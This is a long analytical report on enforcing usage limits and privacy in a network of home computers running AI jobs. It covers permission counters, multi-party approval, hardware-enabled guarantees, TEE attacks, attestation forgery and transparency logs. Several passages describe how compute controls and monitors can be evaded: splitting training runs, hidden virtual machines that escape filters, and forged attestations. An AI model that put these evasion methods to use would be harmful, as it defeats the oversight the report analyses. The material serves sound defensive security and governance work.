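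The length of a permission determines how quickly the company can withdraw it. Suppose the company decides at 14:00 to cut off a customer using 1,000 devices. A device that renewed its ten-minute permission at 13:59 can continue until 14:09. If renewals are evenly spread, the devices continue for an average of five minutes, and the customer gets about 83 more hours of computing in total (1,000 × 5 minutes).

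Shorter permissions reduce the delay but put more load on the counter. With all 50,000 devices in use, the figures would be:

| Permission lasts | Longest delay | Average delay | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 833 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 83 |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.6 |

Short permissions also make the network more fragile. If the counter fails and nobody repairs it, every device stops within ten minutes.

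The counter limits each account separately, so a customer with ten accounts can get 1,000 valid permissions for each and use 10,000 devices, a fifth of the network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to enforce limits through hardware and the companies that control it, describes the same problem in cloud computing. It cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a large language model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been passed off as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. To prevent this in the example network, the company would have to verify customers' identities and count permissions per person or business instead of per account. A customer could still get around this limit by having nine friends open accounts.

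The company can close one loophole in Rule C by having devices refuse every job that lacks a permission, including the company's own. But if the company runs the counter, it can issue itself unlimited permissions. A device cannot check whether its permission is the customer's 900th or 9,000th. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in a policy engine run by one organization. They propose running the rules inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and keeping the records on a ledger that several parties hold.

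### Approval by two of three reviewers

For a larger job, the reviewers sign a statement such as "Account 4182 may use up to 3,000 devices until 18:00 on Friday." The statement is specific because a customer could reuse a vague approval for a different job. The counter then checks the signatures using a procedure that Petrie and Aarne set out for software updates. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list of reviewers, counts each reviewer only once, and accepts the approval when it has two valid signatures.

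Requiring more signatures protects better against stolen keys but causes more delays. Suppose each reviewer's key has a 5% chance of being stolen within a year, each reviewer is unavailable 10% of the time, and all of these events are independent:

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that enough reviewers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 99.9% |
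| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of the three keys looks like a good compromise, but the theft figures depend heavily on each key's theft being independent of the others. If one administrator manages the laptops that hold all three reviewers' keys, a thief who gets the administrator's password may get all three.

Someone also has to control the list of reviewers. In the example network, the software team signs each release, so it could publish an update that replaces the reviewers' keys with its own, and every later approval would still carry valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different levels of approval for different changes. A small adjustment within a fixed range might need a simple majority, while a change to the whole system might need a larger one. For Rule C, any update that affects the cap or the list of reviewers should need the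 existing reviewers' signatures as well as the software team's.

### What a machine can and cannot check

Software can enforce a rule if the answer depends on data that it can compare or count.

| Limit | What the software checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models | The file's hash against a signed list | A customer uses an approved model to do harm |
| At most 1,000 devices | Unexpired permissions for the account | One customer has several accounts |
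| Only devices in a certain region | How fast the device answers a known server | The result is imprecise |
| Two reviewers must approve | Signatures against the reviewers' public keys | The customer deceives the reviewers |
| Only for testing one's own software | Nothing that settles the question | A person has to judge the customer's claim |
| No harm to other people | Nothing that settles the question | The harm may happen later and elsewhere |

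Software can check a device's location because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a device answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the device is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow connection can make the device seem farther away but not closer. Petrie and colleagues say this method can typically identify only which country a device is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

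Software cannot check the purpose of a computing job in this way. Petrie and colleagues accept that a chip running a search for flaws in a program cannot detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. The chip also cannot determine who ultimately benefits from a job.

Software can still enforce a decision that a person has made about purpose. In a second hospital example from Kassem and colleagues, several institutions train a model together without sharing patients' records. Software checks the training method, its settings and the number of institutions taking part. A trusted third party reads the research proposal and judges what the researcher intends. The project can begin only when the researcher has the necessary permissions, which are only as reliable as the third party's judgment.

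### Rules built into AI chips

Petrie and colleagues propose putting enforcement inside the hardware, in what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A sealed enclosure would contain an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys, and it could also disable the chip permanently. The rules they suggest include:

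- No training run may use more than a set amount of computation.
- Developers must test certain models at regular intervals during training, and the chip stops if a model exceeds a set level of capability.
- Powerful models may run only on approved chips with particular safeguards in place.
- A chip works only if it can show that it is in a permitted place or has a current license.

The guarantee processor could also block a chip whose owner has not installed an update for, say, three months. Petrie and colleagues do not expect chips to check every important rule automatically, because many safety properties do not yet have precise enough definitions. They also discuss a version that only verifies what users have done and leaves governments to respond.

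FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Ansari rates such mechanisms on four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype) and speculative (an idea with no clear way to build it). Several of his ratings are relevant to the example network:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Possible use in the example network |
|---|---|---|
| A provider refuses service to a customer | Currently deployable | The coordinator stops assigning the customer's jobs |
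| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Linking several accounts to one customer |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Limits on place |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | A cap on computation instead of devices |
| A chip that stops when its license expires | Requires R&D | Expiring permissions that an owner could not easily remove |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative | Approval by two of three reviewers |

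Ansari based the ratings on published work, not on his own tests. The "speculative" rating, which refers to governments or other parties jointly controlling large training runs, is also too harsh for the example network. A coordinator that checks two signatures before assigning devices needs no new hardware, although its designers would still have to choose the signers and decide what happens if one does not respond, which are two of the problems Ansari lists.

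New chips would also take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other hardware in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started work when their report appeared in April 2025, the new chips would displace the old ones around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne therefore also considered adding parts to existing machines and changing the chips' built-in software, which would be quicker but in some ways less secure.

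### What changes on home computers

Petrie and Aarne designed flexHEGs for data centers, which house many AI chips together and which inspectors can visit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on treaties between governments, recommends enforcement only on specialized AI chips and not on "individuals' personal communication devices". Ansari warns that a TEE that is secure under the assumptions made for a data center may not be as secure in devices outside one.

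Some features that may suit a guarded data center would be unacceptable in people's homes. One is a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip after a suspected break-in. If 0.1% of the computers in the example network had a false alarm each year, 50 owners would lose expensive hardware for no reason.

Home computers could also be too small for the rules to apply. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small groups of chips with slow outside connections to run anything, partly because criminals could obtain that much computing power anyway. A single home computer fits this description. But a customer who sends separate jobs to 50,000 home computers does not need fast connections between them, so the network could do a lot of work while every device remained exempt. Capping the customer's total would still require the shared counter.

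In a network of home computers, the easiest place to enforce limits on customers is the coordinator, because their jobs normally pass through it. The coordinator can refuse to forward a banned model or to send a job to a 1,001st device, even if none of the devices can be trusted. Checks on the devices are more useful for limiting the coordinator itself. For example, a device can be set up to reject the company's order to join a large job unless two reviewers have signed it, provided the device has a trustworthy way to determine the job's size.

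### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit how people used graphics cards they had bought. Gamers were struggling to buy the cards, which were also popular for mining cryptocurrency. Wuebbling (2021) announced in a Nvidia blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by around 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time, so the limit also served its commercial interests.

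NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was skeptical, because miners would need to defeat only one driver and could then use it on every RTX 3060.

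The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia confirmed that it had mistakenly released a driver without the limit. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* also reported that outsiders had modified a card. An image showed it mining at 45 million hashes per second, compared with 20 to 25 million under the limit and 40 to 45 million without it.

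In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that Nvidia was nevertheless extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. The limit lasted longer on these cards, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said its software could mine at full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

The limiter could detect the type of calculation being run but not its purpose. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter reacted only to Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so miners of some other currencies kept their full speed. A student who ran the same algorithm as Ethereum miners for a class project would presumably have been slowed down too.

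Miners also had a strong financial motive to get around the limit, which roughly halved what a card could earn from Ethereum. Nvidia could not easily withdraw the driver it had released by mistake, because people who had downloaded it could keep using it. Nvidia could have made that driver stop working if the cards had needed expiring permissions that stated a minimum software version. But every gamer's card would then have had to contact Nvidia regularly for permission to run at full speed, which many owners would probably have found worse than the shortage.

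The Nvidia case is only one example, and the limiter had neither expiring permissions nor a service that could refuse to supply jobs. The case is still a good reason to doubt claims that nobody can remove a limit from a consumer device, especially when removing it is profitable.

### Can private requests still be monitored?

Rule A also hides requests for malicious software from the company. A critic might conclude that a responsible company should give up the rule and read the requests.

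The post from MIRI on monitoring inside TEEs, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, describes a way to avoid this choice. Software inside the TEE passes every request through a safety filter before the model sees it. The filter sends suspicious requests to a second private AI system, which decides what to do with them. The software also records how much computing each job used, without recording what the customer wrote, and it can require a signature showing that the customer has permission to use the model. Outsiders can confirm through attestation that this software is in place.

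The second system matters because filters make many mistakes. Suppose the example network handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Suppose also that its filter catches 54% of the malicious requests, as Llama Guard 3 did in the guardrail tests, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The filter would then flag 54 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones a day. Employees who reviewed every flagged request would read about 185 innocent requests for each malicious one. Using a second AI system avoids having employees intrude on customers in this way, but that system will also make mistakes, so customers would need a way to appeal.

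A dishonest operator could also run a second virtual machine without the filter on the same hardware. The attestation for the monitored machine would remain valid because it covers only that machine. The MIRI post gives a rough calculation for a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of the capacity, it would take

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

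to reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use and network traffic. They could also set surprise tasks that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. Electricity use would reveal much less in a private home, where the owner may simply be playing a game.

The proposal answers the critic, but it relies on TEEs, which most home computers lack. The company behind the example network could instead run the filter in a TEE on a rented server, which would check every request that passed through it and then encrypt the request for a home computer. The company's staff would not see the requests, but the owners of the home computers still could, so this arrangement would not fully satisfy Rule A.

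### Power over the rules

Limits that devices enforce give a lot of power to whoever writes them. If 50,000 computers obey any correctly signed rule, the people with the signing keys can exclude a competitor, favor their own jobs or shut down the network within ten minutes. A company that relies on written terms instead has to find and confront each person who disobeys. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can set a chip's rules can exert great power over its use very cheaply.

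Their main answer is to require approval from several parties. If a permission needs k signatures from a group of n people, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. An exception to Rule C needs two of three signatures, so two reviewers can block it. For everyday permissions, the company could give keys to three organizations and accept a signature from any one of them. No organization could then shut out a customer alone, because all three would have to refuse. But excluding a real criminal would also be harder, since one careless organization could keep renewing the permission.

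Requiring everyone's signature creates a different danger, because any one signer can block an update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a government that discovers a flaw in the chips, secretly uses it to escape the rules and then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. Everyone else would remain bound by the rules. If only two of three signatures were required, a single signer could not block the repair.

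Designers can also guarantee that some uses always remain available. Petrie and colleagues compare this minimum to a bill of rights. For example, a chip might always run certain approved models, even after its license expires. But nobody can reliably withdraw such a guarantee if one of those models later turns out to be dangerous.

Shared approval works only if the signers are willing to disagree with one another. Ansari considers the objection to remote shutdown mainly political, because many governments would not let a foreign power disable their computers. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility on its own authority. The owners in the example network have less bargaining power than a government. If the company chooses all three reviewers, pays them and can dismiss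 them, requiring two signatures does little to limit its power.

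## What remains of the guarantees when the owner holds the hardware

Everything a device proves about itself depends on keys inside its hardware. In a device network, an owner may have sole physical access to that hardware for years and can open the case without anyone else noticing.

### Protection designed for guarded buildings

Intel and AMD designed the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in their current server processors for data centers, where someone else guards the machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an author who works at the blockchain company Ritual, Google protects its data centers with armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control.

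Isolation, attestation and custody are separate guarantees that people often confuse. Isolation keeps other software away from a job, and attestation identifies the software that was loaded. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether it is safe from tampering. Chip manufacturers supply isolation and attestation, but custody depends on whoever runs the building. In a device network that person is the device's owner, whom the trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to keep out.

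A customer cannot tell from a standard attestation where the machine is. Google publishes the startup firmware for its protected virtual machines, and Ritual points out that anyone could run it on suitable hardware in a basement. The resulting attestation would look just like one from Google's data center, because Google does not sign a statement that it owns the machine.

### What researchers achieved in 2025

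In September and October 2025, researchers announced three physical attacks on server TEEs. In all three, the attacker needs direct access to the machine to connect a small device to its memory.

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on machines with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
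| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on machines with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and attestation keys |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk about the research. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also overcame defenses that manufacturers added after BadRAM, an earlier attack that used $10 of equipment.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed both WireTap and TEE.fail. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reported that WireTap worked on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the results to DDR5 and therefore to the newest TEEs. Installing every update did not prevent TEE.fail. The researchers wrote on a website about the attack, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that some of the attestation keys came from "fully updated machines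 in trusted status".

According to the Ritual author, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives only three minutes for TEE.fail, but adds that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement is a second obstacle for a data center technician who has a few minutes beside a server. Owners at home already administer their own operating systems and can take as long as they like.

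The prices cover only parts and leave out expertise. However, SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the TEE.fail team published the schematics of its device, so later attackers would not have to design one from scratch.

### Why Intel and AMD call the attacks out of scope

Intel and AMD both exclude attackers with this kind of physical access from their threat models, which state which attackers a product is meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement released with the research, lists several generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and says that the findings do not change this position. According to the Ritual author, AMD planned no firmware updates either, and Intel cannot repair its memory encryption by updating the processor's built-in software, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

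The exclusion follows from the market these products serve. TEEs once ran mainly on personal computer hardware, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to protected virtual machines on server processors. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, says Intel dropped stronger memory protection when it moved to a cloud-only setting. A cloud company that controls physical access to its servers could reasonably accept the weaker protection.

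The exclusion leaves a gap even in a data center. Cloud customers often buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the cloud company's staff. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the Battering RAM team works, says attackers could reach a server through maintenance staff or government surveillance programs and leave no trace. The Ritual author thinks such an attack would be hard to hide, because someone has to bring equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and several people may find out. Both can be right, since an attack that leaves no trace on the server may still have witnesses, though in a private home there may be none.

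Customers may not know about the exclusion. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) quotes the technology site Ars Technica on "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use TEEs. If the company behind the example network bought servers with TEEs and put them in owners' homes, it would be promising customers protection that the manufacturers do not claim to provide.

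### How far one stolen key reaches

An attacker who reads one machine's memory learns what that machine was working on. With the machine's attestation key, the attacker can also sign statements about software that the machine never loaded. TEE.fail reports forging a statement for Intel's TDX with nonsensical measurements, which Intel's verification software gave the highest trust level.

A real attacker would instead fill in the measurements of approved software and their own public key. A verifier would find a genuine signature from the manufacturer, the right nonce and the expected measurements. Customers would then encrypt their requests with the attacker's key, and the attacker could answer them from any computer, even one with no TEE. A protected graphics processor would not help, because the researchers used keys taken from the main processor to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection as well.

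The damage depends on what the network entrusts to each device. To demonstrate WireTap, researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps data private. This gave them the consensus seed, which the network's approved machines share, so breaking one machine exposed a secret that protected the others too.

The example network would make the same mistake if it distributed an encrypted secret commercial model and gave every device that passes attestation the same decryption key. One forged attestation would give an attacker the whole model. Changing the key afterward would protect later models but not the copy the attacker already has. Requests are less exposed if customers encrypt each one for a particular device, because a device with a forged attestation can read only the requests sent to it.

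Intel's attestations include an identifier for each processor, so once the company knows which chip an attacker has broken, it can reject further attestations from that chip. But a forged attestation with the right measurements gives the company no reason to suspect the chip.

### One success among 50,000 owners

Suppose every computer in the example network had a TEE, and each owner had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking theirs in a given year. For any one customer's request, that sounds safe. The chance that at least one of the 50,000 owners succeeds is

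1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%, and on average five would succeed. The result changes quickly with the assumed chance for each owner:

| Chance for each owner | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39.3% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

If a network gives every device the same secret, that secret will therefore probably leak unless successful attacks are extremely rare. Nobody has measured the true rate for home owners, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration.

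The calculation also assumes that owners succeed or fail independently, which might not hold if someone sells a ready-made attack kit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a kit appears during the year, that 1% of owners would use it successfully, and that nobody succeeds without it. Each owner's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000 (1% × 1%). But the network now has a 99% chance of no successful attacks all year and a 1% chance of about 500, which a company that planned for five broken devices would be badly unprepared to handle.

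### How many requests a broken device receives

If the coordinator assigns every request to a random device, one broken device receives 1 in 50,000 requests. At a million requests a day, its owner could read about 20 a day. Five broken devices would expose about 100 a day, or 0.01% of all requests, and the attackers could not choose whose requests they got.

That is a real protection for the occasional customer, but less so for a heavy user. With five broken devices, a customer who sends one request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure. A business that sends 100 requests a day sends 36,500 a year, and the chance that at least one of them reaches a broken device is

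1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶,⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.974

or about 97.4%. The business would lose only three or four requests on average, which may be tolerable if each contains a product description and disastrous if one contains a password.

Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with every new message. If a customer sends 20 messages and the coordinator picks a new random device for each, up to 20 owners receive some or all of the conversation, and the chance of exposure rises to about 0.2%. Keeping the conversation on one randomly chosen device leaves the chance at 0.01%, but if that device is broken, its owner sees the whole conversation.

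An attacker can get a much larger share if the coordinator prefers some devices to others, and coordinators have good reasons to do so. Darkbloom told prospective owners in May 2026 that their earnings would depend on their reputation and uptime, among other things. An attacker could try to attract jobs in several ways:

- They could answer from a fast rented server that never goes offline while using a forged attestation to pose as a home computer. A coordinator that rewards speed and reliability would send it more work.
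- They could offer a model that few devices can run. Darkbloom's largest models need a Mac with at least 128 gigabytes of memory. If only 100 devices in the example network could run a certain model, one broken device among them would receive 1% of the requests for it, 500 times its share under random assignment to the whole network.
- They could register the same stolen key many times. If the coordinator accepted 500 imaginary devices this way, the attacker would receive about 1% of all requests, or nearly 10,000 a day.

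The coordinator can stop repeated registrations by accepting each processor's identifier only once, and it can cap how much work each device receives. If no device could get more than twice the average share, five broken devices would receive at most 0.02% of requests. The cap would leave some of the fastest machines idle and would help little with models that only a few devices can run. Only the coordinator can apply the cap, so customers would still depend on the coordinator to assign jobs honestly.

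Random assignment protects against false answers better than it protects privacy. Suppose the coordinator sends a job to three random devices and compares their answers, and that honest devices always agree. If five devices in the network are broken, the chance that all three chosen devices are broken is less than one in a trillion, so an honest device would almost certainly expose a false answer. But sending the request to three devices instead of one triples the chance that a broken device reads it, to about 3 in 10,000.

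### Darkbloom and the M5 exploit

The 2025 attacks targeted Intel and AMD servers, and their published results do not show that the same equipment would work on a Mac. Darkbloom's Macs rely instead on restrictions that macOS places on the owner. In July 2026 Darkbloom claimed that these restrictions blocked every software attack, leaving physical probing of the memory chips as "the only remaining attack".

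By then there was public evidence against this claim. In May, the security firm Calif announced an exploit for macOS 26.4.1 on Macs with Apple's M5 chip. It gave an ordinary user account full administrator access without tampering with the hardware. The exploit corrupted the macOS kernel's memory despite Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defense in the M5 that Apple spent five years building to stop such attacks. Calif's team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview.

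Darkbloom already assumes that a Mac's owner has administrator access, so that access alone would not defeat it. But Calif's team obtained administrator access by corrupting the kernel, which enforces the restrictions that protect Darkbloom's process. An owner who can do the same may be able to get around those restrictions while the Mac is running. Darkbloom's argument that an owner would first have to restart the Mac therefore holds only if the kernel has no flaw that the owner can exploit.

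Darkbloom also checked every five minutes that System Integrity Protection and Secure Boot, two of the Mac's main security settings, were still on. An owner who exploited the kernel without changing either setting could presumably pass these checks. In the same July documentation, Darkbloom described forging one of its two levels of attestation as difficult "though not impossible". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a single physical attack remains.

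Calif's result does not show that anyone read a Darkbloom customer's request. The team did not report testing Darkbloom, reading the memory of a process protected in this way, or extracting a key from the Secure Enclave. An attacker would have needed more work to turn the exploit into an attack on the network. The exploit applied to a particular version of macOS, and Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

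Darkbloom has since dropped the claim and tightened its entry requirements. By November, a Mac joining the network for the first time needed macOS 27 or later, according to its installation guide, so new machines should have the fix. Macs that joined earlier may keep an older form of authorization, and the program can still run on macOS 14. Darkbloom does not document how many of these Macs run a version of macOS without the fix.

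The evidence therefore refutes the July claim, but Darkbloom's protections still stop an owner who has no working kernel exploit, which is probably almost everyone. The Ritual author, whose company uses competing technology, compares their strength to that of a hardened software container, well below hardware isolation. Darkbloom has one advantage over the servers in the 2025 attacks, because Apple can repair a flaw in macOS with an update. But owners decide when to install updates, and there will probably be more flaws. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July, though it did not say how many could affect a system like Darkbloom's.

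### Keeping physical attackers out

Defenders have several answers to physical attacks, but each of them makes it harder for a new device to join.

| Defense | Which new devices can join | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved locations | Servers in accepted data centers | Staff or a government may have access |
| Operator allowlist | Devices whose operators the network has approved | An approved operator may be dishonest |
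| Proof of custody | Machines that a trusted party vouches for | The trusted party may be wrong or lie |
| Several roots of trust | Devices with all the required hardware or endorsements | One attack may defeat more than one root |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-resistant hardware | Newly built devices | The hardware may fail or have flaws of its own |

BuilderNet, a Flashbots system that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, combines the first two. Operators need permission to take part and must run their machines in approved cloud environments. BuilderNet also checks each machine's attestation and accepts connections only from listed internet addresses. The TEE.fail team demonstrated its attack on a copy of the BuilderNet software in a laboratory. Flashbots replied that the real system was unaffected, because an attacker could not get physical access to an approved cloud machine and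 a forged attestation would not get past the address list.

The reply is convincing as far as outside attackers are concerned, but it also shows how much of BuilderNet's security comes from the cloud companies and the list of operators. If the example network adopted the same rule, none of its 50,000 home computers would qualify. An owner could take part only by renting a server from an approved cloud, and the company could rent that server itself.

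A rule that relies on a few cloud companies also gives governments convenient places to make demands. The Ritual post notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. One reader objected that the post's first half gives reasons to distrust cloud companies and its second half recommends relying on them. The author replied that a data center keeps attackers from physically holding the machine, but conceded that it does not solve the problem of government pressure.

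An allowlist can in principle include people who keep the hardware at home. WireTap recommends that networks restrict who can join as a trusted machine, and several affected networks have since added restrictions. For the example network, approval would mean checking 50,000 people's identities. That would make owners easier to punish, but it would not show what they will later do with the computers in their homes. Whoever keeps the list can also use it to exclude competitors.

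Proof of custody would let a network accept more data centers without manually approving each operator. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. If someone resets the processor to its factory state, its identifier changes and the old endorsement no longer applies. According to the Ritual post, this should help smaller hosting companies compete with the large clouds, though Intel had not released the necessary tools when the post appeared. The idea fails in a home because the owner controls the machine, so the signed statement would only be another promise from the owner.

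Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies, relies on witnesses who check that a provider has a particular machine. Only this manual version is operating so far. One-hour visits to every home in the example network would alone take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. An owner could also open the case the day after the visit. Flashbots hopes to use proofs of this kind to admit any machine in an approved data center, which would make BuilderNet more open but still exclude homes.

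Another defense is to require statements from several roots of trust. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, adds its own signed evidence to the chip manufacturer's. If an attacking owner needed two keys and had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting each, the chance of getting both would be 1 in 100 million. Across 50,000 such owners, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.05%, compared with 99.3% if one key were enough.

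Two keys are hard to make independent when both are in the same house. TEE.fail let researchers defeat Nvidia's GPU protection with keys from an Intel or AMD processor, so involving a second manufacturer did not add a second barrier. A signature from a data center operator is more independent, because the attacker does not hold the operator's key, but requiring one brings back the restriction on location. Each additional requirement also excludes owners who lack the hardware to meet it.

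Better hardware could eventually let a network accept devices in homes without trusting their owners. Tamper-evident hardware shows when someone has opened it, and tamper-resistant hardware makes its secrets hard to extract even after someone opens it. Flashbots launched the Trustless TEE Initiative, which is studying chips that don't store their signing key. Such a chip would recreate the key when needed from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing would tend to destroy. The Ritual paper describes this part of the work as a four-year program, while a complete new TEE still needs a feasibility study.

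Requiring such hardware would keep the example network open to anyone who bought it. But it would exclude the computers that owners already have, which are the reason the network is cheap.

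## What independent review adds

Suppose every computer in the example network could prove through remote attestation that it runs the company's official software, but that software contains a line that sends every thousandth request to the company's own servers. All 50,000 computers would pass attestation, because it checks only that they loaded the approved program. At a million requests a day, that program would break Rule A about 1,000 times a day.

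To find that line, somebody has to examine the program and judge whether it obeys the rule. Customers have little reason to accept the company's judgment, since the company wrote the program. In an independent review, people the company does not control examine the program and are free to publish what they find.

### Testing whether a review is independent

Companies use the word "independent" for very different arrangements. Five questions help to tell them apart:

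- Who pays? Reviewers who hope for another contract next year have a reason to be gentle.
- Who sets the scope? If the company lets reviewers examine the device software but not the coordinator, their report could be accurate and still miss the place where staff can read requests.
- What access do the reviewers get? They may see all the source code and the live servers, or only what the company has already made public.
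- Who may publish? If reviewers need the company's permission, customers may never hear about a bad result.
- Does the review continue after updates? An audit of one version does not cover the next.

Hardly any review does well on all five. Companies usually give access to their full source code and live servers only to auditors they have hired, while independent outsiders have to work with published material. A paid audit can therefore find flaws that outsiders cannot, so the company's payment is a reason to treat the result with caution but not to ignore it.

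### From source code to the program that runs

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. A reviewer who reads the source code of the example network's software can look for every place where the software stores or sends a request. This is the most direct way to find the extra line, but it can fail, because large programs contain errors that careful readers miss, and a dishonest programmer can make a harmful line look like an ordinary mistake.

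The company could also show reviewers clean source code and send devices a binary made from something else. Attestation provides the binary's hash, but a reviewer can't compare that with the source code directly. A reproducible build connects them:

1. The company publishes the source code and the exact versions of the compiler and other tools.
2. A reviewer compiles the source code on their own computer.
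3. The reviewer hashes the resulting binary and compares it with the hash in the devices' attestations.

If the hashes match, the devices loaded a program made from that source code. Ordinary software often fails this test even when everyone is honest, because a compiler may insert the date or a folder name into the binary, which changes the hash. Developers have to find and remove each of these differences. Reviewers must also trust the compiler, since a compromised one could add the same hidden code to everybody's copy.

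Without a reproducible build, reviewers can still study the binary. They know it is the file that runs, but they have to work out what it does from machine instructions, usually without the names and comments that make source code readable.

### Transparency logs

Reviewers can examine only the software versions they know about. The company could send a special version to the devices serving one customer and show reviewers the ordinary one. A transparency log, a public record in which people can detect removed or altered entries, makes this harder. If customers' software rejects any device whose measurement is missing from the log, the company must publicly record the special version before using it.

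A log typically combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one value remains. The toy hash used earlier for attestation can illustrate this: it joins the digits, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a log holds four releases with the hashes 120, 345, 671 and 208.

| Combined hashes | Joined values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First and second releases | 120345 | 705 |
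| Third and fourth releases | 671208 | 227 |
| The two results | 705227 | 348 |

The final value, 348, is the root, which the log's operator signs and publishes. To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends a customer two numbers, 208 and 705. The customer already has the release's hash, 671, and calculates 227 and then 348, which matches the root. If somebody had replaced that release with one whose hash was 672, the root would have been 351.

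Four entries require two extra hashes, eight require three, and each further doubling adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰, therefore needs 20. Real hashes such as SHA-256 are 32 bytes long, so the whole proof takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

Downloading every entry's hash would take about 33.6 megabytes. A phone can easily check a 640-byte proof each time it connects to a service.

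A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log grows to eight releases, and the four new ones combine to 516. Joining the old root, 348, with 516 gives a new root of 563. A customer who saved the old root needs only 516 to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

### Two customers, two histories

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. It could show most customers the log with root 348 and show one victim a log with root 351, in which the third release is the altered one. The victim's proofs would all be valid for root 351, and later additions to that log would be consistent with it. Neither log contains evidence of the other, so people can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

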